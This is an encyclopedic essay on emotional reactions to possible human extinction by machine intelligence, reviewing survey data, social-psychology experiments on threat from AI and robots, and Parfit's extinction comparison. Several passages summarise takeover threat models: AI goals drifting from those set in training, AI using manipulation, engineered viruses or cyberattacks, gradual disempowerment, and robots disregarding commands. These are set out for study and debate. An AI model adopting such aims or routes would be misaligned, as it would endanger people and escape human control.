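# Emotional reactions to human extinction and machine intelligence, and their place in argument

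## The claims that arouse emotion and the three questions they raise

The thought that machines might surpass, replace or destroy humanity mostly arouses fear, revulsion and grief, but sometimes elation. Machine intelligence here means artificial systems that match or exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. Psychologists study these emotional reactions much as they study reactions to other hazards. Philosophers are also interested in them because people on every side of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) accuse their opponents of relying on feelings instead of reasons. Even if the accusation is true, it is not obvious when it counts against what the opponent believes.

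Alan Turing was already discussing people's dread of thinking machines in 1950, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of machine intelligence to a wide readership in 2014. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The subject reached the front pages again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

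### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind such warnings comes in many versions. Most of them share these premises:

1. Machines may come to match and then exceed human abilities.
2. The aims of such machines may differ from human aims.
3. Machines with greater abilities and different aims could displace or destroy humanity.
4. The displacement or destruction of humanity would be a great loss.

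The premises about ability, aims and power concern matters of fact. Evidence from engineering and biology bears on them, and events could prove them wrong. The premise about loss is a value judgment. No experiment could show that the end of humanity would be bad, and someone could accept the other three premises and still reject this one. Together, the four premises support only the modest conclusion that building machine intelligence carries some chance of a great loss. To conclude that companies should slow down or stop, one needs further premises about the drawbacks of doing so and whether it would work.

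The forecasts about ability are less firm than they look. The research group AI Impacts runs a recurring survey of published AI researchers, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the latest results. As a group, the respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, their date was 2098. Machines that do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. More recently, in November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,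 according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The premise about aims does not require malice. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an advanced machine is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the Earth, then parts of space, into paper-clip factories. The machine has nothing against people, but they are in the way or consist of useful material. Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, once wrote that such a machine probably "doesn't care about us much either way", a remark collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further. They argue that the goals engineers specify in training will no longer be the ones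 that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of neural networks, which they grow rather than design. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their case.

Critics challenge the premise about power most strongly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, lists manipulation through talk, engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the ways a machine could do the damage. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a working pathogen is like building with Lego without the instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that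 nobody has a way to prove or disprove claims of this kind. Even a catastrophe that killed billions would leave survivors, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whatever devastated the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to reach everyone who was left. These objections are stronger against a sudden massacre than against the slower route that David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described to the Los Angeles Times, in which people hand over more and more decisions to machines because it is convenient.

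The factual premises form a chain, and a little arithmetic shows how much turns on each link. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.8 that machines will exceed human abilities this century. She also has a credence of 0.5 that the machines' aims will conflict with ours if they do, and of 0.25 that they will destroy or permanently subdue us if both of those things happen. Her credence in catastrophe by this route is the product:

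0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1

The product is 10%. A colleague who halves the two later figures gets 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, modest differences in judgement or mood at each step compound into a large difference in the result. The product also leaves out other routes, such as people using AI to kill one another.

### Extinction, replacement and obsolescence

"Displace or destroy" covers several outcomes, which differ in what remains afterwards. People feel differently about them, so it helps to keep them apart.

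Extinction in the strict sense means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Soares explicitly uses the word this way; he told Scripps News that he means "the last human drawing the last breath". The prospect typically arouses dread, for oneself and one's children, and a kind of advance grief for everything that would end.

Replacement by machine successors would also be biological extinction, but the machines might continue human science or art, or start projects that no human would have understood. The change need not be violent, since the last people could die of old age. Many people react to this prospect with revulsion or a sense of betrayal, while others feel something closer to a parent's pride. Successionists hold that such a handover would be acceptable or even good.

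*Human obsolescence* is the condition in which machines do everything that people valued themselves for doing, whether or not people survive. Suppose everyone survives, and is perhaps rich, but a mathematician knows that a machine will reach any theorem before she does. She might feel humiliation, envy or grief over her lost purpose, but not fear of death. The word "just" in the title of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) implies that obsolescence is the lesser fate, and most readers will probably agree. It may still arouse feelings at least as strong, because a person can picture losing her profession much more easily than she can picture the loss of the species.

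An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential future. Replacement qualifies unless we count the successors' future as humanity's. Obsolescence alone may not, because people with nothing useful left to do might still own the machines and vote on what they are used for. It is unclear whether people could keep that control for long. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which many social systems each drift away from human influence, with no single moment of defeat. This could be an existential catastrophe even though people would survive it.

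### Two things called posthumanism

The premise about loss contains the word "humanity", and *posthumanism* is the usual name for doubts about that word. It covers two traditions that have surprisingly little in common, one that denies human beings a fixed or privileged place and one that expects or welcomes successors to present humans.

In critical posthumanism, a field within the humanities, Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles, Rosi Braidotti and others attack a picture of the human being that they trace to the Enlightenment: a rational, self-contained individual who stands above animals and tools. They argue that nobody ever fitted this picture, because people have always been entangled with other creatures and with their own tools. They also argue that the powerful used it to rank some humans below others. The end they describe is the end of this way of thinking about humans. Their view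 includes no prediction that a superhuman machine will arrive, and Hayles wrote against the dream that a mind could leave its body and live in a computer.

Transhumanists, by contrast, want to change the human organism. They think people should use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence, and they use "posthuman" to mean a future being, perhaps one's own much-altered self. They keep most of the humanist esteem for reason and individual choice, which critical posthumanists distrust. Transhumanism does not imply a wish for extinction either. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association and later wrote the most widely read warning about superintelligent machines, so the same person can evidently hope for posthumans and fear machines.

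The two traditions challenge different parts of the argument. A critical posthumanist may ask whether the human supremacy that people are horrified to lose was worth having. A transhumanist may ask whether enhanced or artificial descendants would count as part of "us". If they would, some forms of replacement would be no loss.

### What people believe in late 2026

People in AI use the half-joking term *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom", for the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that "doom" means extinction to some and permanent disempowerment to others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a lower threshold, under which a loss of over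 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years if business continued as usual. None of these figures is a measured frequency. Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and says in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

The best-known evidence of researchers' views is the AI Impacts survey, which asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next round, which went out in December 2024 but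 was not published until September 2026, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose to 18.3%, so the middle of the field seems to have moved more than its extremes. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania takes this spread to mean that the field cannot agree on anything. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies.

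The public is also uneasy. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% said they were not. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). A poll for Politico two weeks earlier found that 17% thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Both polls came soon after Coxon's resignation and may have measured alarm near its peak. Some critics object to exchanging probability estimates at all. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the story of an all-powerful machine on everyone else, and that people should dispute the story itself.

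### How likely, how bad, and what to do

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a much-read scenario called *AI 2027*, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that "unfortunately" an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, now seemed likely to come in 2027. He added that he was "scared, sad, and angry", in words that Mother Jones quotes. A forecast, an evaluation and a report of emotion arrive almost in one breath. A reader who wants to know whether to share his alarm has to take them apart, and there are three questions to ask:

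- How likely is the outcome?
- How bad would it be?
- What should people do about it?

How likely the outcome is depends on the premises about ability, aims and power, and how bad it would be depends on the premise about loss. What to do depends on both answers and on the downsides of the alternatives, so two people with the same p(doom) can disagree completely about whether to halt research.

Emotion bears differently on each question. *Affect* is the felt quality of good or bad that a thing calls up, from faint unease at a word to full emotions such as fear and grief. When a plane shakes, a man who is afraid of flying may be half convinced that it will crash, even though the drive to the airport was more dangerous mile for mile. His fear is a poor guide to how likely a crash is but a much better guide to how bad one would be. It rightly presents death in a crash as terrible, and it may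 show him more vividly than calm reflection would how much he wants to see his children grow up. The fear doesn't settle by itself what he should do, because driving the whole way instead would raise his chance of dying.

The comparison with fear of flying is limited because nobody has a record of encounters with machines more capable than people. A frightened passenger can correct his fear by looking at the record of millions of safe flights. Someone who suspects that fear has raised her estimate of the risk of extinction, or that comfort has lowered it, has to re-examine the premises behind it instead.

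## Why being surpassed by machines is felt as a threat

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early description of people who reject a factual claim because they dread its consequences. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed the objections he expected to the idea that a machine could think. He called one of them the "Heads in the Sand" objection: the consequences of thinking machines "would be too dreadful", so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so."

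The reasoning is obviously bad when stated this plainly, because it infers whether an outcome can happen from how bad it would be. Turing admitted that people seldom express it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who consider the matter at all. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and they would like that superiority to be necessary, because then they could not lose it. He saw no need to refute the objection. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it "in the transmigration of souls".

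With the joke, Turing rejected only the inference that thinking machines are impossible because they would be dreadful. He did not deny that there was something to dread. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing called this kind of objection "purely emotional" but added that even people who accepted the possibility of intellectual rivals found the prospect very disagreeable. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he said that if machines came to think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if we could still switch them off. He said that being overtaken by pigs or rats would be just as humiliating, but nobody worries about it because people have lived beside those animals for so long without their getting much cleverer.

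Turing also guessed that intellectuals feel the objection most strongly, since they value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Gonçalves reads such remarks as satire against intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. Other scholars see them as only gentle mockery. On either reading, Turing offered no data to support his guess about intellectuals' motives.

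### How a prized trait becomes a source of threat

Social identity theory, from social psychology, explains why a clever machine might trouble people who have nothing practical to lose. According to the theory, people define themselves partly through the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to be clearly different from others. *Distinctiveness threat* is the discomfort they feel when something outside the group seems to share what makes the group special.

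Suppose a man believes that reasoned speech raises people above the animals, and he takes some pride in belonging to the species that has it, though he is no great speaker himself. Then a program on his phone explains his tax return in better sentences than he could write. If reasoned speech made people special, either the program is special too or people are less special than he thought. He feels devalued, although he still has his job and the program has helped him. To protect himself, he might deny that the program really reasons, or decide that something else, such as love or humour, was the essence of being human all along. Or he might turn against the machine and want to keep it out of people's lives.

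People are especially exposed to this threat because of the traits they chose to be proud of. Benoît Monin, a professor of organizational behaviour at Stanford, says in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) that people who compared themselves with animals pointed to language, reason and logic. Those traits seemed a safe basis for human worth because no animal came close on them, but they are also among the things that engineers have most successfully built into computers.

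The theory also covers impostors, people who claim to belong to a group but don't qualify, such as self-declared vegetarians who eat meat. Group members often react harshly to them because they blur what membership means. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, suggest that a robot that could pass for a person is in a similar position, even if it never decided to deceive anyone.

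### Denying that the machine has the trait

Turing met with so much denial of what machines could do that he gave it its own heading. People would grant that machines could do everything he had mentioned, but insist that nobody would ever make one do some other thing, such as learn from experience, tell right from wrong, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things usually did not persuade them. Turing thought that people found any such method "really rather base" simply because it was mechanical.

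Monin and the psychologist Erik Santoro noticed something similar decades later, when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. When people discussed each milestone, they drifted to what machines could not yet do. In Simmons' report, Monin recalls people dismissing the advances as "just mimicry and pattern matching", and he replies that humans learn by imitation too. Most people cannot play the board game Go, so they were not defending their own skill at it.

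Hurt pride is only one explanation for why people deny that machines could do certain things. Turing offered a more ordinary one, which he called scientific induction. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useless outside one narrow purpose, will conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People can make this mistake without feeling threatened, and a counterexample should correct it. A defensive person would presumably name a new task that machines can't do each time a machine managed the old one. One could therefore tell the two explanations apart by watching what people say after a machine does what they had called impossible.

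Some denials may also be correct. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that if a machine could discuss its sonnet sensibly under questioning, Jefferson would probably stop calling its replies an easy contrivance. Machines can now hold such a conversation, and people still disagree about whether they feel anything. A person can agree with Jefferson for good philosophical reasons, without worrying about her own standing.

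Art is a cleaner case because experimenters can hide who made a picture. Samo and Highhouse (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Art*, found that people could not accurately tell whether a human or a machine had made an artwork. They also cite earlier research that found a bias against AI art. Someone who stops admiring a painting when she learns that a machine made it has not found a flaw in the picture. Her change of mind looks like denial, but it could also be a reasonable preference. Many people value a painting partly as a record of what another person saw and took trouble over, much as they prefer a letter from a friend to an identical one from a stranger.

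### Moving the boundary of the human

Santoro and Monin suspected that people who feel threatened by AI change their criteria for being human. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. According to Simmons, they first listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having culture, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, as the researchers had intended.

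In the main test, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read an article about the remarkable traits of trees. All of them then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. The AI readers rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree readers did. The effect appeared again in a later experiment in which participants were only told that AI was improving. The researchers also tested whether the effect arose because readers were treating a nonhuman thing as a person or guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear.

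However, Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits that humans share with machines, and this half of the prediction failed. Santoro notes that participants didn't call logic less central to human nature, even if humans are no longer the best at it. "Moving the goalposts" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because participants put more weight on other traits without putting less on the shared ones.

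Another explanation involves no threat. What seems essential to a thing often depends on what one compares it with. Someone who has just read about motorcycles will probably say that pedals make a bicycle a bicycle, while someone who has just read about unicycles will mention the two wheels. An article about AI may likewise just remind readers how people differ from AI. The evidence for defensiveness would be stronger if the readers who felt most threatened also changed their ratings the most.

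The age of the experiments also matters. In a summary written for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened. Familiarity might have dulled the reaction. But the list of distinctively human traits may also be out of date, because a person who jokes with a chatbot every day may no longer think that humour and personality belong only to humans. The theory predicts that she will put more weight on the traits that still seem uniquely human, perhaps having a body or being mortal. The existing experiments do not show whether she does this or stops caring about what separates humans from machines.

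### Rejecting the machine

Ferrari and her colleagues studied outright rejection, using robots that resembled people to different degrees. In their first study, published in 2016, 182 participants recruited by email and Facebook each saw photographs of one robot. It was either a mechanical robot that looked nothing like a person, a humanoid with a roughly human shape, or an android built as a copy of a human body. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about the damage such a robot might do, such as that it seemed to "lessen the value of human existence". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

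| Robot | How human it looked (mean) | Perceived damage to humans and their identity (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1.22 | 2.19 |
| Humanoid | 2.15 | 2.62 |
| Android | 4.91 | 3.23 |

People rated androids about one point more damaging than mechanical robots. This is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a fairly large effect. But the midpoint of the scale, 4, meant "neither agree nor disagree". On average, even the people who saw androids disagreed that the robot would do damage, though less firmly than those who saw mechanical robots.

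To explain the difference, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Each step from mechanical to humanoid to android raised the rating of human appearance by 1.84 points, and each extra point of human appearance went with 0.39 points more perceived damage. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through appearance of about 0.7 points, and the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People also credited androids with slightly more capacity to feel pain and joy, but this did not explain the perceived damage. So in this experiment, people reacted to how human the robots looked, and whether they thought the robots had minds seems to have made little difference.

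Two features of the questions weaken that conclusion. One of the three statements used to measure appearance was that the robot looks "too much like a human", which is already a complaint. People who dislike a robot for any reason may agree with it, and this would inflate the link between appearance and damage. The damage score also combines different worries, because one statement was about the value of human existence, while others were that the robot could easily serve evil purposes and that it would "soon control humans". Someone might agree with these last two because she fears for her safety, without thinking about what makes humans special.

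In a second study, Ferrari and colleagues measured the threat to distinctiveness directly. They showed all three types of robot to 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, and asked questions such as whether each type gave the impression that the differences between machines and humans had become "increasingly flimsy". The students judged androids the most threatening to the distinction, and this judgement accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids. The result supports the theory, though the sample was small and unusually uniform.

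A humanlike robot may seem like a threatening rival only when people believe it can also outperform them. Researchers compared an android with a less humanlike robot, and told some participants that robots of this generation could outperform people. Participants who were not told this found the android no more threatening than the other robot. Among those who were told, the ones who saw the android were less willing to support robotics research.

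### Threats to identity, livelihood and safety

A machine can threaten someone's sense of being special, her income or her life, and these threats call for different replies. Turing discussed the first two separately in two 1951 broadcasts. In one, he spoke of humanity being humbled as a species. In the other, he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. That reply may comfort someone worried about her income, but it makes the humiliation worse because it implies that even intellectuals would struggle to understand the machines.

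Psychologists similarly distinguish identity threats, to human uniqueness, from realistic threats, to jobs, resources and safety. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, measured both. American participants watched a video of robots performing tasks. Some were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those who believed the robots were autonomous found robots in general more threatening in both ways, viewed them more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor.

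This is a problem for the view that fear of AI comes from wounded vanity. When people learn that a robot can ignore orders, much of their reaction seems to concern what the robot might do or take. That worry is sensible, because a machine that can disregard commands is, other things being equal, more dangerous than one that cannot. The premises about aims and power in the argument for catastrophe concern this same danger.

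Distinctiveness threat also fits that argument poorly. The paper-clip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment doesn't need a face or a sense of humour to be dangerous, and people might feel no threat to their identity from a factory controller. A lifelike android that can only nod and blink may make people very uneasy even though it can't hurt anyone. If people judged danger by this feeling alone, they would worry about the wrong machines. Some philosophers treat revulsion as a source of moral knowledge, but even they would not use it to estimate what a machine can do.

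Feeling threatened by machines can also affect how people treat each other. According to *The invisible shift*, a report by the business school Esade on research by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues, people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose theirs first. The researchers attribute this to a belief that any gain for technology or outsiders must be a loss for locals. The threat to their livelihood seems to have made people define their own group more narrowly, in a way that excluded other humans.

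The distinction also helps in assessing Turing's guess about intellectuals. If education made people more sensitive to rivals in thinking, we might expect graduates to react more strongly to humanlike machines. Ferrari and her colleagues found no significant effect of education on perceived damage in their first study, though most participants had a degree. Dong, Conway and three co-authors, whose survey of 20 countries is discussed below, cite earlier work in which people with less income and education reported more fear of robots and AI. Those people may have more reason to fear for their jobs. These findings don't refute Turing, because a degree is a crude measure of how much someone's pride depends on thinking, and androids threaten people by their looks. A fair test would present philosophers and programmers with a machine that is better than they are at philosophy and programming.

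### Shame, pleasure and a lower view of people

Denial, boundary-moving and rejection all protect the idea that humans are superior. Some people instead accept that the machine is better and feel ashamed. The German philosopher Günther Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame" in a 1956 book whose title translates as *The Obsolescence of Man*. In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire for humanity, and his name stands for pride in what people can make. Anders thought this pride had turned into shame. He described a companion at an exhibition of machines who hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed by how clumsy they were beside such perfect machines.

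In Anders' account, people are ashamed that they were born and not made. Their bodies are the result of chance, cannot be redesigned, and wear out without a supply of spare parts. Turing had noticed the same contrast in 1951, when he remarked that there would be no question of the machines dying. People who suffer from Promethean shame judge themselves by the machine's standards, such as precision and durability, and have no wish to keep machines at a distance. The experiments described above would probably fail to detect this shame, because such people might rate the machine favourably and support more research.

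N. Katherine Hayles, the critical posthumanist, thinks that the prospect of a posthuman future causes both terror and pleasure. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she traces the terror to the prefix "post", which suggests that something will supersede humans and that they may not last much longer. The pleasure comes from escaping an old idea of what a human being is. Someone who never believed that her worth depended on being the most rational thing in the world can watch a machine reason without feeling diminished, and might even enjoy rethinking what she is.

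Hayles removes the belief that gives rise to distinctiveness threat. That could work very well against humiliation, but it offers much less to a translator who cannot pay her rent and nothing to people whom a machine is about to kill, and Hayles does not claim otherwise. The economist Robin Hanson criticizes the defensive reactions on different grounds. He calls them "othering", by which he means treating machines as alien and therefore as deserving suspicion.

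Humans do not always benefit when people stop insisting on the boundary between themselves and machines. PsyPost reports an experiment in which participants watched a robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to accept harsh treatment of workers, including invasive tracking. The researchers attribute this to assimilation, in which people begin to seem more like machines as machines seem more like people. Distinctiveness theory would instead predict that viewers emphasise what is special about humans, so reconciling the two accounts requires some further condition that determines which reaction occurs.

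### How fear varies with country and occupation

The same machine can inspire hope and fear in one person. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. In one pair, ease and obsolescence, people hope that machines will free them from work but fear becoming redundant once that happens. A retired accountant might describe a piece of software as a relief and a newly qualified one might call it a disaster, and both could be right. Cave and Dihal think that control makes the difference, since ease is pleasant as long as people can decide what the machines do and share in the results.

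If so, fear should depend a good deal on the job and on what people expect of whoever does it. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. Participants first rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needs each of eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They then rated how far AI could have these traits at its full potential. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

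Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in every country, while AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17 of the 20. To test whether chance could explain the differences between countries, the researchers built 20 artificial countries by drawing respondents at random from the whole sample. Across the six jobs, the variance in fear was at most 4.2 between the artificial countries and at least 13.2 between the real ones, far more than chance would produce. Yet wealth, religiosity, individualism and several other national characteristics did not correlate significantly with fear for any of the jobs.

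The researchers attribute the fear to a mismatch between what a job requires and what AI can supply. For each person and job, they counted how many of the eight traits AI could supply to the level that the person thought the job required. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear. The count explained only 0.4% of the variation among individuals, but about 40% of the variation in averages across countries and jobs, because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to individuals. It is therefore useful for predicting which jobs will cause alarm in which country, but almost useless for predicting whether a particular person is afraid. China, Japan and Turkey did not follow the pattern.

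These results seem to contradict the idea of distinctiveness threat. If people wanted to protect human uniqueness, a machine with warmth and imagination should frighten them more, but Dong and colleagues found that people were less afraid when they thought AI had the traits a job needs. One reason may be that the survey measured a different fear. A patient may fear an AI doctor because she expects it to be a bad doctor that will not care whether she lives, whereas the man with the talkative phone is troubled by how capable the machine is.

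In the same data, once the researchers held the number of matches and the requirements of the job constant, people who credited AI with more human traits were slightly more afraid of it. This might be distinctiveness threat, or it might only mean that some people choose high numbers on every scale. The survey asked about particular jobs, not extinction or takeover, so it cannot show whether people who fear an AI doctor also have a high p(doom). The experiments with robots and articles recorded reactions within minutes and cannot show what anyone believes about AI risk after thinking it over.

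People also misjudge how afraid others are. When Dong and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the fear felt by most people in their country, the answers stayed close to the respondents' own fear, adjusted slightly upward, and most respondents overestimated the average. In two countries, the researchers offered half of the sample a reward for accuracy, but this did not improve the estimates.

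The explanation based on traits fails most clearly for judges. People feared machine judges considerably more than it predicts, and the survey doesn't show why. The explanation could be missing a trait, such as mercy. The nature of the job could also be responsible, because a judge can take away a person's money, children or freedom. Perhaps people would object to giving a machine that power even if they thought it wise and fair.

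## How people feel about and judge the end of humanity

Someone who dislikes lifelike androids or AI doctors may have no particular view about how bad human extinction would be. To study people's views on extinction, psychologists have borrowed a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Most people think that extinction would be very bad, but only a minority think that it would be much worse than a catastrophe that nearly wiped us out.

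### Parfit's comparison

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank peace as the best and the death of everyone as the worst. Parfit then asked whether the difference is greater between peace and near-extinction or between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, since it accounts for almost all the deaths. He chose the second, because only extinction also prevents everyone who could have lived later from existing. If he was right, extinction is *uniquely bad*.

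In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a modified version of the comparison to the public. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they left out the nuclear war. They also lowered the death toll of the near-extinction from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

Suppose that eight billion people are alive and that every death is equally bad. The step to near-extinction then involves 6.4 billion deaths. The final step involves only 1.6 billion, but it also involves the loss of humanity's future. Extinction is uniquely bad if

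1.6 billion deaths + the lost future > 6.4 billion deaths

To agree with Parfit, a person therefore has to judge the lost future worse than 4.8 billion deaths. With his original 99%, it would have to be worse than 7.84 billion, so the new version makes it somewhat easier to agree.

Bostrom estimates, conservatively in his view, that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, more than a million for each person alive today. If the loss of a future life is even a thousandth as bad as a death, the loss of all those lives would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and Parfit's conclusion follows. But some people see no loss when a happy person never comes into existence. They would need another reason to agree with Parfit, such as the end of science or of the species itself.

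### What the experiments found

Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Participants also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.01 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7). Because the question was yes-or-no, it doesn't show whether any of the other 22% were indifferent to extinction or would welcome it. *The End of the World*, a proposal by the research institute ORI to survey the public, allows for both attitudes.

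In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants each read one of five versions of the comparison. The control group read the plain version. In the animals version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In the sterilization version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The reminder version added a request to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. In the utopia version, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct.

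Most people in every group ranked the three outcomes as Parfit did, and the researchers asked only those people about the size of the steps. They repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also tried the control and utopia versions on 196 Oxford students and on 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows what share of those who answered the question found extinction uniquely bad.

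| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit predicted the public's answer correctly, but that answer is easy to change. The reminder added little that readers of the plain version could not have worked out themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it.

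The pattern remains if we include the people left out for unusual rankings and count them all as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British shares then become 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% for utopia.

People who already worried about existential risk agreed with Parfit without prompting. The researchers suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for working on the problem. It could also result from that work, because anyone who spends much time among such people will probably come across Parfit's argument. Only 28 people in this group answered the question in the control version, so the 86% is a rough figure.

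### Does sympathy explain the answers?

Schubert and colleagues attribute the control group's answers partly to strong sympathy for the victims. They think this leads people to focus on the immediate death and suffering, by which measure near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction, and to neglect the lost future. In a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert says the team chose zebras because people probably empathise less with a dying zebra than with a dying person, and sterilization because they thought people would feel less strongly about it than about death.

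However, the researchers report no measure of what participants felt. They inferred sympathy from how answers changed between versions, which differ in more than their emotional effect. Nobody dies in the sterilization version, so even a judge without emotions would find less immediate harm in it and give relatively more weight to the lost future. With zebras, people may be applying a habit from conservation campaigns, which usually focus on saving the species rather than individual animals. Researchers could test the explanation properly by asking participants how they feel, or by describing the victims more vividly while keeping the number of deaths the same. If sympathy is responsible, the vivid description should make fewer people agree with Parfit.

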